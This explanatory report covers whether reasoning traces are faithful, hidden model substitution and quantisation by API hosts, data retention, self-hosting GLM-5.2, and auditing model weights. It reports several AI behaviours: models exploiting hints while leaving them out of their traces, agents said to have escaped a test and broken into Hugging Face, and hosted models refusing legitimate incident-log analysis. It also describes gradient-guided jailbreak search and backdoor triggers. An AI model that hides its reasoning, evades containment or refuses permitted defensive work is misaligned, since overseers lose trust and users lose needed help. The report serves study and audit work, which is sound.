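A trace is only useful as an explanation if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. Others implied that the model had obtained the answer through unauthorised access. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's 39%.

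In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings that rewarded it for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The model learned to exploit the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in most settings fewer than 2% of its traces mentioned doing so.

Both models are now old, and the test was hard for traces to pass because a model can follow a simple hint without mentioning it. Later in 2025, the evaluation group METR gave models clues that were too complicated to use without written working, and found that the traces almost always revealed their use. Fixing a bug is usually more like METR's test than Anthropic's because it takes many steps. A trace is therefore likely to be a better guide to how an agent tackled a difficult bug than to whether a small detail in the prompt influenced it.

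A newer worry is that training can make traces misleading. If training rewards a model partly for what its trace contains, the model may learn to write traces that look good while its behaviour stays the same. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that Anthropic has mistakenly trained models this way several times ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for the trace). Redwood, an AI safety organisation, warns that people may see such a model misbehave and wrongly conclude from its trace that it didn't mean to. Later models that learn from these traces could partly inherit the problem. Redwood describes this as a risk and doesn't measure how misleading the traces have become. But the risk gives developers a legitimate reason to keep traces private, since a company whose customers read every trace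 will be tempted to train them to look presentable.

A programmer is better off with the full trace than without it. If it contains a plan to delete the failing test, she can find out before accepting the fix. If it contains nothing suspicious, she has learned much less and should still check the code. With an open-weight model, she can also test the full trace, though not a summary, by cutting it short or changing a step and having the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that part of the text.

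### When a different model answers

Sometimes a different model from the one the user selected writes the reply. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* calls classifiers. When a classifier flagged a request about biology or cybersecurity, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered instead, and the user could see that the model had changed.

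Anthropic treated requests about developing advanced AI models differently. Fable 5 would still answer them, but Anthropic would secretly make it less effective by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page system card, and that AI researchers and developers began protesting within hours of the release.

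Anthropic had told the public about the practice, but it would not have told the people affected. Although the percentage was low, no user could tell whether a poor answer was one of the weakened ones. A researcher measuring how well Fable 5 could do AI research might have tested the weakened version without knowing it. Secrecy does have an advantage, because a visible block invites the user to rephrase the request and try again. Anthropic soon gave way, admitted that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and began sending these requests visibly to Opus 4.8 as well. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusals.

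Claude's apps now display a notice when the model changes and name the model that wrote the reply, according to Anthropic. As of Fable 5.2, Opus 5 answers flagged requests about biology and AI development, while Opus 4.8 answers those about offensive cybersecurity. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Users who turn off automatic switching can edit a blocked message or send it to another model, which is useful because the filters also catch some legitimate work.

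On the API, a flagged request produces a refusal unless the customer has set up a fallback. With a fallback, the response names the model that answered, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains. The customer's software can log that name with every reply, but Anthropic's server supplies it, and the customer can't inspect the model itself.

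## How can a user check which model is answering?

The model name in an API response is a label that the server fills in, and asking the assistant what it is doesn't help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a system prompt to tell Google's Gemma and two other open-weight models that they were Meta's Llama, and the models usually identified themselves as Llama. Even without such a prompt, models rarely gave correct answers about their own size or numerical precision. To find out which model is running, a user has to test the replies or get some kind of proof from the server.

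### Substitution and quantisation

The crudest deception is substitution, where the seller charges for one model and runs another. Much of the evidence concerns "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 more cheaply or in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of these services in use in 187 academic papers. They tested eight models at each of three services by fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the model didn't match the one advertised. At two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model that costs far less to run.

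Not every mismatch looks like fraud. In four of the eleven cases, the fingerprint pointed to a larger or newer model than the advertised one, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, which would be unlikely to save money. Some of these may be errors. When the researchers tested the method on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones and missed 5% of the substitutions. A match doesn't guarantee quality either. The fingerprint for Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three services, but the model answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% on Google's own API.

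Quantisation is a subtler change that stores each weight with fewer bits, for example eight or four instead of 16, so that the model uses less memory and is cheaper to run. The loss of accuracy can be small. Cai and colleagues found that an 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on a general knowledge test, compared with 78.2% for the original. But the much smaller Llama 3 8B fell from 20% to 15% on a maths test. Hosts don't always mention quantisation. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine hosting providers in summer 2024 and found that only Together AI disclosed that it quantised models.

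*FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists other ways hosts can cut costs: skipping some of the model's layers, limiting how much text it can take in, limiting how much it can reason, and reusing an answer to a similar earlier request.

### Server faults and silent changes

A company can also run the right weights badly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that degraded Claude in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers raised this to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers, and their follow-up messages tended to go there too. Another bug put Thai or Chinese characters into some English replies. The third sometimes excluded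 the most probable token when the model was choosing the next one.

Anthropic's own tests missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The company said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Users often suspect otherwise, usually without good evidence, so Willison thought a confirmed case was worth noting in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. Anthropic's policy is not to change a model's weights without changing its version number, but a faulty server can still lower quality under the same version number.

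Changes to the harness caused a similar problem in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes in Claude Code. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, which it announced in the product. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, making Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words. Together with other prompt changes, this hurt coding quality, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop. Some users cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026). The API was unaffected, so a customer testing Claude there would not have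 detected these problems.

Hosts of open-weight models make unannounced changes too. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They detected nine changes across 14 endpoints at Fireworks, and 11 across 71 at Chutes. They can't tell new weights from new hardware or software with this method, so some of these changes may have been harmless.

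### Comparing two sets of replies

A model can give many different replies to the same prompt, so a single odd reply doesn't prove that a different model is answering. Gao and colleagues therefore compare distributions of replies. Their null hypothesis is that, for the chosen prompts, the endpoint produces each possible reply with the same probability as the reference model does. The reference model is usually a copy of the published weights that the auditor runs.

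In their main experiments, the researchers used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia. They collected an average of ten replies per prompt from each side, with up to 50 tokens per reply. They then took pairs of replies to the same prompt and counted the positions at which the two had the same token. The distance between the two sides is:

distance = average matches within the reference + average matches within the endpoint − 2 × average matches between the two

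If the same model wrote everything, a reference reply resembles an endpoint reply as much as it resembles another reference reply, and the distance is close to zero. Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy. An auditor can test whether it is too large to be chance by shuffling all the replies into two random piles, recomputing the distance, and repeating this many times. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the same model wrote all the replies.

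The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% in trials with known alterations, such as quantisation and hidden watermarks. Gao and colleagues then applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models. They compared each endpoint with Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision and flagged it only if it differed from both, so that ordinary 16-bit hosting wouldn't count as a fault. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

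The test flagged 11 endpoints: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as an entirely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

These results are from 2024 and don't show how the same companies perform now. A flag also doesn't show what the host changed or whether the replies got worse. On a coding test, the distance between two endpoints was only moderately correlated with the gap in their accuracy. Together AI passed every test despite its disclosed quantisation, so passing doesn't prove that a host changed nothing. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no host learned of the results before publication.

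### How many replies does a test need?

Suppose the true model answers a multiple-choice question with "A" 70% of the time, and the model that is really running does so 60% of the time. A user wants no more than a 5% chance of flagging an honest host and an 80% chance of catching this substitution. If she can only collect replies from both models, the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number she needs from each:

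n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4))² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 356

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% limit on false alarms in either direction, and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The two rates average 0.65 and differ by 0.1.

If she has the weights, she doesn't need to estimate the 70%. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it writes one, so she can run the question once and read off the probability of "A". This assumes that the model answers with a single letter and that she knows the host's settings. Chance now affects only the replies from the served model:

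n = (1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 172

The true model would answer "A" in about 120 of 172 replies. The user would flag the host if she counted 108 or fewer "A" answers, or 133 or more.

She would need many more replies if the host cheats only some of the time. If it uses the substitute for one request in ten, the rate of "A" falls only to 69%, and she would need about 16,600 replies even if she had the weights.

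### Hosts that cheat selectively

A host can defeat some tests by mixing in a few replies from a substitute model. Cai and colleagues found that when a host answered only 20% of requests with a quantised model, the test by Gao and colleagues did no better than chance. Software trained to recognise a model's writing style couldn't tell quantised models from the originals even without any mixing. A host could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model, so an auditor should use fresh prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

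An auditor who has the advertised model's weights can do better by examining each reply separately. The method in *API-TAIL* (2026) runs that model over every returned reply and measures how unlikely the tokens are under it. Honest hosts use different temperatures (which control how randomly a model picks its words), repetition penalties and system prompts. These settings tend to shift the scores of all the replies together, so the method first corrects for a shift across the whole batch and then counts the replies that still look very unlikely.

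On 26 apparently honest endpoints, the method's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, detected no substitution under comparable conditions. The method is still less effective when the substitute closely resembles the advertised model. In one setting, it almost never detected that Qwen3.8-27B had been replaced with the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B.

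Fingerprints can also be imitated. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites research in which a weaker model was fine-tuned to pass as another. For coding agents and similar products, *AgentProv* (2026) proposes checking which tools the model chooses in set situations, because small prompt changes affect these choices less than they affect the wording of a reply.

### What can users of closed models compare?

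Users of a closed model don't have this kind of reference, but those who buy access from a reseller can compare its answers with those from the developer's own API. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions that the genuine model answers consistently, favouring those that a cheaper model tends to answer differently. It caught all 155 substitutions in its main trial and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine endpoints. But users still have to trust the official API, which they can check only by comparing the model's current answers with its earlier ones.

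Such comparisons have become cheap. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent each endpoint a very short prompt, such as the letter "x", and recorded the probabilities the endpoint returned for the first token of the reply. In their experiments, this method detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with 146 dollars for the test by Gao and colleagues. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned these probabilities.

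*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model from the text of its replies alone. At the lowest temperature, a model nearly always starts its reply to a given prompt with the same token. For some prompts, though, two tokens are almost equally likely to come first, and a tiny change to the model can alter how often each appears. The researchers find these prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They repeat the chosen prompts later and check whether the mix of answers has changed. They found suitable prompts for most of the 131 endpoints they tested, at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier methods that also use only the text of replies.

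An alarm from either method shows only that something has changed since the first measurement. If a developer served a quantised model from the first day, the user would have no records of the unquantised model to compare it with. A user who holds open weights can detect this, because their reference comes from the weights and not from what the host served earlier.

### Tests by the model's developer

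The developer of an open-weight model has a reason to check hosts, since users may blame the model when a host runs it badly. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI kept hearing about strange benchmark scores for its K2 Thinking model and traced many of them to incorrect decoding settings, such as the temperature. Further testing showed widespread differences between its own API and those of other hosts.

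Moonshot responded with the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of six tests, most of which anyone can download. The first checks whether a host enforces the required settings. Others cover images, tool calls and coding. One has the model write very long solutions to competition maths problems, because the effects of quantisation and memory bugs may not show up in short answers. The full set takes about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot also plans to publish a leaderboard of hosts.

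Moonshot sells access to the same models, so it benefits if rival hosts look unreliable. However, a host that disputes a result can rerun most of the tests. The tests are better at detecting mistakes than fraud, because a dishonest host could recognise many of the questions.

### Hardware attestation and other proofs

Hardware attestation gives the user evidence from the server's processor, so they don't have to infer the model from its replies. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that protects programs and data from outside access, even by the host. The system computes hashes of the server software and the weights. A hash is a short code that changes completely if even one bit of a file changes. The processor signs these hashes with a key built into the hardware, and the user compares them with the hashes of the published files.

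Nvidia supports this on its Hopper and Blackwell processors. Cai and colleagues measured how much it slowed a server running Llama 3 8B on a single processor. Output speed fell by less than 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once, and by about 15% when it handled one. The largest current models run on many processors, so these figures may not apply to them.

Attestation only works if the host agrees to offer it, and the user has to trust the processor's manufacturer. The server software must also be public, or the user can learn very little from its hash. Even then, attestation shows which software is running, not whether it works properly. A processor would have signed both Anthropic's faulty server code and the corrected version. The developer of a closed model could publish a hash without releasing the weights. Users could then confirm that the file hadn't changed, but they couldn't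 examine it.

Another option is to repeat some of the host's calculations. This is difficult because the same weights give slightly different numbers on different hardware, or when the server handles other requests at the same time. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test of whether the differences are small enough to be ordinary numerical noise. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a method in which the host also reports details such as how many requests it processed together, so that a checker can reproduce the result exactly.

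Cryptographic proofs could show that a reply came from particular weights without anyone having to trust the hardware, but they have been too slow for everyday use. *Sable* (2026) cites an earlier system that needed up to fifteen minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model, which is far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Checking downloaded files

People who run a model on their own machine don't have to trust a host, but they do need to check that the files are genuine. They can check the publisher, whose account name comes before the slash in a Hugging Face address, and compare the files' hash with one that the developer has published somewhere other than the download page. They can also check the file format, because files in the older pickle format can run code when a program loads them, whereas the safetensors format stores only the weights and some descriptive data. These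 checks don't rule out hidden behaviour in genuine weights.

In May 2026, attackers uploaded a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text. The real one, released in April, was at openai/privacy-filter, and the fake was at Open-OSS/privacy-filter, according to The Hacker News (2026). HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attackers copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. The script printed fake training output and then, on Windows, secretly downloaded a program that stole saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

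The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, believes the attackers almost certainly inflated these numbers. Nearly all the accounts that liked the page had names that looked automatically generated. The company also found six more repositories with a nearly identical script, including one named after DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

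Checking the publisher would have exposed the fake. Comparing hashes would have helped only if the user had taken the correct hash from OpenAI, since a hash on the attackers' page would have matched their files. Storing the weights in a safe format would not have helped, because the malicious code was in a separate script. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the script on Windows to wipe the machine and change every password stored there.

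## What changes when technical users run the model themselves?

A programmer who runs a model on her own server doesn't have to trust a provider with her data or worry that the provider will change the model. But she takes over the provider's work, from buying processors to watching for misuse. Maor (2026) writes in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that organisations are turning to open-weight models for lower costs, data privacy and greater control, but that many of them neglect the risks. Download counts are a poor guide to how many organisations run open-weight models, because one company may download a model repeatedly and another may never use its copy.

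### What providers store and train on

Providers of closed assistants differ in whether they train on users' data and how long they keep it. OpenAI sets out its consumer terms in *Data controls in ChatGPT* and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic in *How long do you store my data?*, and Google in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). The main documents for business customers are OpenAI's guide to API data and Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which applies to Anthropic's most capable models.

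| Service | Does the provider train on the data? | How long does it keep the data? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, unless the user switches this off | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | If the user allows it | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training |
| Gemini, personal accounts | Yes for adults, unless they turn off "Keep Activity" | 18 months by default; 72 hours with "Keep Activity" off |
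| OpenAI API | No, unless the customer opts in | Usually up to 30 days, though some features store data until the customer deletes it |
| Claude Fable 5.2 for businesses | No, unless the customer gives permission | At least 30 days by default |

The consumer terms have exceptions that are easy to miss. A ChatGPT user who has switched off training but gives an answer a thumbs-up may still let OpenAI train on the whole conversation. Codex has a separate setting for material from the user's coding environment. If Google's human reviewers have read a Gemini chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. Anthropic keeps chats for up to two years if its automated systems flag them as breaking the rules.

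For businesses, the dispute is mostly about data retention. Many regulated companies want zero data retention, meaning the provider stores neither the prompt nor the reply after answering. OpenAI offers this to approved API customers. Anthropic stopped offering it for its most capable models when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse shows up only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt hoping one will work. By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored conversations, and the company logs every exception.

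Banks, hospitals and law firms found this hard to accept because many have rules about who may see their data. On 19 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* that it would keep offering zero retention and add automated checks for patterns across requests. The content would stay on infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, and gave eligible customers zero retention for Fable until the system was ready. Both companies can withdraw these arrangements in some circumstances, so a customer with strict legal duties should read the contract closely.

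A company that runs the model itself can decide what to store and for how long. It can log every prompt, reasoning trace, tool call and reply. If something goes wrong, it doesn't have to ask a provider for missing records. But a coding agent's logs can easily contain passwords and customer records, so the company also has to protect those logs.

### How Claude Fable 5 disappeared for nearly three weeks

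Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department.

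Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that it understood the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards.

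The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work and that weaker models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

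Fable came back with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. A customer who had built a product on Fable in its first three days would have lost access to the model without notice, then got back a version that refused more of her work.

Few customers can have depended heavily on a three-day-old model, and they could use Claude Opus 4.8 in the meantime. The same order would have done more damage if it had covered an older model or all of Anthropic's models.

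Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the suspension and cited the order as evidence that customers could not rely on American models, The Next Web reports. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 16 June under an MIT licence, according to Nvidia's listing. Nobody can remotely switch off a copy on a company's own server, and the company can keep using it under that licence even though the later GLM-5.3 has a more restrictive one. A government could still forbid companies to use the model, but they would have the files and could plan their own move to another model.

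A version that never changes also keeps its faults. When a developer fixes a weakness in a closed model, every customer gets the fix, but someone running her own copy has to hear about the new version, test it and install it.

### How Hugging Face investigated a break-in

Self-hosting also gives users some control over what the model refuses. They write the system prompt, and if that isn't enough, they can fine-tune the model or replace it. Z.ai's *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* page lists two sets of fine-tuning tools. This control became important in July 2026, when Hugging Face discovered an intruder in its systems.

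The intruder was a group of AI agents. Forlini's (2026) *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* reports that they were active from 9 to 13 July, and that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that they were its own models, which had escaped from a test. Hugging Face knew none of this when it began investigating. Its monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, had detected signs of the attack but didn't give the alerts a high enough priority, so staff had no complete picture during the attack, as noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains.

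The security team had to work through a log of more than 17,000 actions to put the events in order, list every credential the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that this kind of work would usually take days.

The team first tried Claude Opus and Claude Fable, which refused much of the work. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish someone studying an attack from someone carrying one out. Fable's new filter, in use for only about two weeks, may have made this worse, but Opus refused as well.

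Hugging Face then installed a 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 on its own servers and used analysis agents to go through the whole log, which took hours. The stolen credentials in the log never left the company's systems. Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines, and changed its alerts so that a serious one now reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

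Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need it. It says that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and that it shared its experience with the providers. Its business depends on open models, so it had some interest in telling this story. But telling it also meant admitting that it had been hacked, and Anthropic itself says that Fable's filters deliberately block some harmless security work.

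A hosting provider's copy of GLM-5.2 might also have analysed the log without refusing, but the team would have had to send another company a file full of its own credentials. Vetted access to a less restricted closed model, which some providers offer to security teams, would have had the same drawback. Hugging Face could avoid sharing the file because it already had suitable processors and people who knew how to set up a model of this size, which most companies could not arrange during a break-in.

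### How much memory does GLM-5.2 need?

Z.ai gives the size of GLM-5.2 as 744 billion parameters. Nvidia lists 753 billion, but the difference changes the results below by only about 1%. The memory for the weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes that each one takes up. At 16 bits, or two bytes, this comes to:

744 billion × 2 bytes = 1,488 billion bytes ≈ 1.5 terabytes

Quantisation reduces the memory needed to run a model. The guide *zai-org/GLM-5.2* from vLLM, a popular program for running models, covers two common types of server. One has eight Nvidia H200 processors with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 in total. The other has eight newer B200 processors with 180 gigabytes each, or 1,440 in total.

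| Version of GLM-5.2 | Memory for the weights | Left over on eight H200s | Left over on eight B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,488 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| 8-bit | 744 GB | 384 GB | 696 GB |
| 4-bit, if every weight shrank | 372 GB | 756 GB | 1,068 GB |
| Nvidia's actual 4-bit version | About 465 GB | Needs newer processors | 975 GB |

Nvidia's 4-bit version, which Hugging Face used, is larger than the simple calculation gives, partly because some of its weights remain at 8 or 16 bits. Nvidia shrank only the "experts", groups of weights that the model chooses among for each token. GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion of its weights for each token, which greatly reduces the calculation but not the processor memory needed, since the next token may need different experts.

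The memory left after loading the model's weights holds the conversations. On a server with eight AMD MI325X processors, vLLM had room for about 1.56 million tokens alongside the 8-bit weights, enough for almost three simultaneous conversations of 524,288 tokens or many more of ordinary length. vLLM recommends the B200 server for running GLM-5.2 with its full context of about a million tokens on Nvidia hardware.

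One commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure wrote that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers can run GLM-5.2 well enough to analyse an attack. The four have 512 gigabytes of memory in total, so Nvidia's 4-bit version of the model would leave only 47 gigabytes for everything else. That might be enough for one analyst who can wait for results, but not for a whole department.

Other models differ enormously in size. The published files of Kimi K3 total 1.56 terabytes, too much for either of the Nvidia servers. Qwen3.6-27B needs about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits and 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, so a good laptop can hold the 4-bit version. Another commenter asked whether that model was good enough to investigate a similar attack, and nobody answered directly.

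### What the operator has to do

After buying a server, the operator still has to set up and maintain the software. vLLM's instructions for GLM-5.2 require a recent version of vLLM, and at one point recommend the latest development version for users who want to combine tool calling with a feature that speeds up replies. The operator also has to limit how much text each conversation may contain and how many conversations may run at once, because the server can run out of memory if these limits are too high. Each update can introduce new bugs, which she has to find without help from a provider's engineers.

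The model may also be worse at the job. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 85.0 for Claude Opus 4.8. The gap is small, but Anthropic had already released the stronger Fable 5 by then. Open-weight models have been ahead on other tasks. The Stack reports that when Kimi K3 came out in July, developers in a blind comparison preferred its web-interface code to that of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. A company should therefore compare models on its own work, using the quantised version it intends to run.

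The operator is responsible for all security. vLLM's sample client code sets the API key to "EMPTY" because the example server doesn't check for one. This is convenient for a first trial on a single machine, but if the operator leaves the server like that on an office network, anyone who can reach it can use the model. The command for one AMD version also lets the server run code that comes with the model's files, so the operator has to trust whoever published them.

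She also has to supply any filters. If she offers the assistant to the public, nobody else is looking for users who abuse it. Anthropic says it looks for signs of stolen customer credentials across many sessions. A self-hosted service has no such protection unless the operator builds it. A small team that uses the model only for its own code can manage with much less, mainly a locked-down network and limits on which commands the agent may run.

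### Who can run it alone?

To run GLM-5.2 comfortably, an organisation needs at least one eight-processor server and someone who can look after it. This is realistic for a bank, a large software company or a university with a computing centre. Owning the server makes most sense if it is busy for much of the day, because it costs nearly as much when idle. Individuals and small firms can run a smaller model, but most will need a hosting provider for GLM-5.2.

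Technical users can also rent a whole server from a cloud company and run their own copy of the model there. They avoid buying a server and keep most of the control, but their data is then on the cloud company's hardware.

| Gain | Own server | Rented server, own copy | Hosting provider's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data stays in house | Yes | No, but the user decides what the server stores | No, the provider's terms apply |
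| Version stays the same | Yes | Yes, as long as the user keeps the files | Only if the provider keeps it |
| User can adjust refusals | Yes, by prompt or fine-tuning | Yes, by prompt or fine-tuning | By prompt, and by fine-tuning if the provider offers it |
| Complete logs | Yes | Yes | Only of what the user sends and receives |

A hosting provider's customers therefore lose the most on privacy, and they have to test whether they are getting the model they pay for. They may also be unable to fine-tune it. Fireworks' *GLM 5.2 FP8* (2026) lists the 8-bit model as available on processors reserved for one customer, but fine-tuning as "not supported".

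People who use an open model such as GLM-5.2 through a provider still have one important advantage over customers of a closed model. If the provider raises its prices, drops the model or adds a filter that blocks their work, they can buy the same model elsewhere or, with enough money, run it themselves. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, its customers could only move to a different model.

A company can also combine these arrangements, for example by using a closed model for most of its programming and keeping an open-weight model ready for confidential files, emergencies and work that the closed model refuses. The open-weight model doesn't have to be the best available, but staff need to have tried it on realistic work before an emergency.

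## What can auditors learn from the weights that queries cannot show?

Auditors who can only send a model questions and read its replies learn how it handles those questions, but not how it would behave in situations nobody thought to test. With the weights, they can also examine what happens inside the model while it produces a reply, and alter the model to see how its behaviour changes.

### Four kinds of access

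Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to any input she sends | Run test questions, try to provoke bad behaviour by hand, or automate the attempts by trial and error |
| Grey-box (partial) | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token | Use those probabilities to guide her attempts |
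| White-box | The weights and all internal activity | Read and change the internal activity, calculate the most effective attacks, fine-tune the model |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, results of the developer's own tests | Check how the developer built the model and trace a problem back to the data or to a decision |

White-box access includes everything in the two rows above it, but outside-the-box access is separate. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 gets white-box access but no training records. An evaluator who reads a closed developer's internal reports may learn a lot about training without having access to the weights.

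Developers can also offer a compromise that Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. The auditor can run any analysis on the developer's machines but cannot copy the weights, so a developer could keep its model closed and still let outsiders look inside it. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2024, the outside audits they knew of had relied on black-box access and a few documents.

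A main objection to black-box audits is that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it receives a particular trigger, so it will pass every test that doesn't contain the trigger. An auditor who uses an API also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault.

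White-box access makes some of these searches much faster. Suppose an auditor wants to find a string of odd words that gets a model to answer a forbidden request. Through an API, she has to try many strings and keep whatever works best. With the weights, she can calculate the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each part of the input would raise the probability of a harmful answer. She can then use the gradient to work out which words to replace next.

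Black-box tests have their own advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats them as the minimum for an informative audit, because they examine the replies that people will receive and work on models of any design. They also carry less risk of a leak. In 2021, Google went further and told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, and Google had an obvious interest in making it. Still, it is fair to ask whether looking inside the model adds much in practice, and researchers have since tested this.

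### How an auditor looks inside a model

Suppose an auditor suspects that an open-weight model secretly favours a particular country. She asks it about a trade dispute and gets a balanced answer. She then runs the model on her own server and asks again while recording its activations, the numbers the model calculates to produce its reply. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers and revises that list in 80 successive layers.

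The logit lens is a quick way to read the list. A model normally calculates next-token probabilities using only the numbers from its last layer. The auditor runs the same calculation on the numbers from an earlier layer. If the country's name ranks among the most probable tokens halfway through the model but never appears in the reply, she has reason to investigate further.

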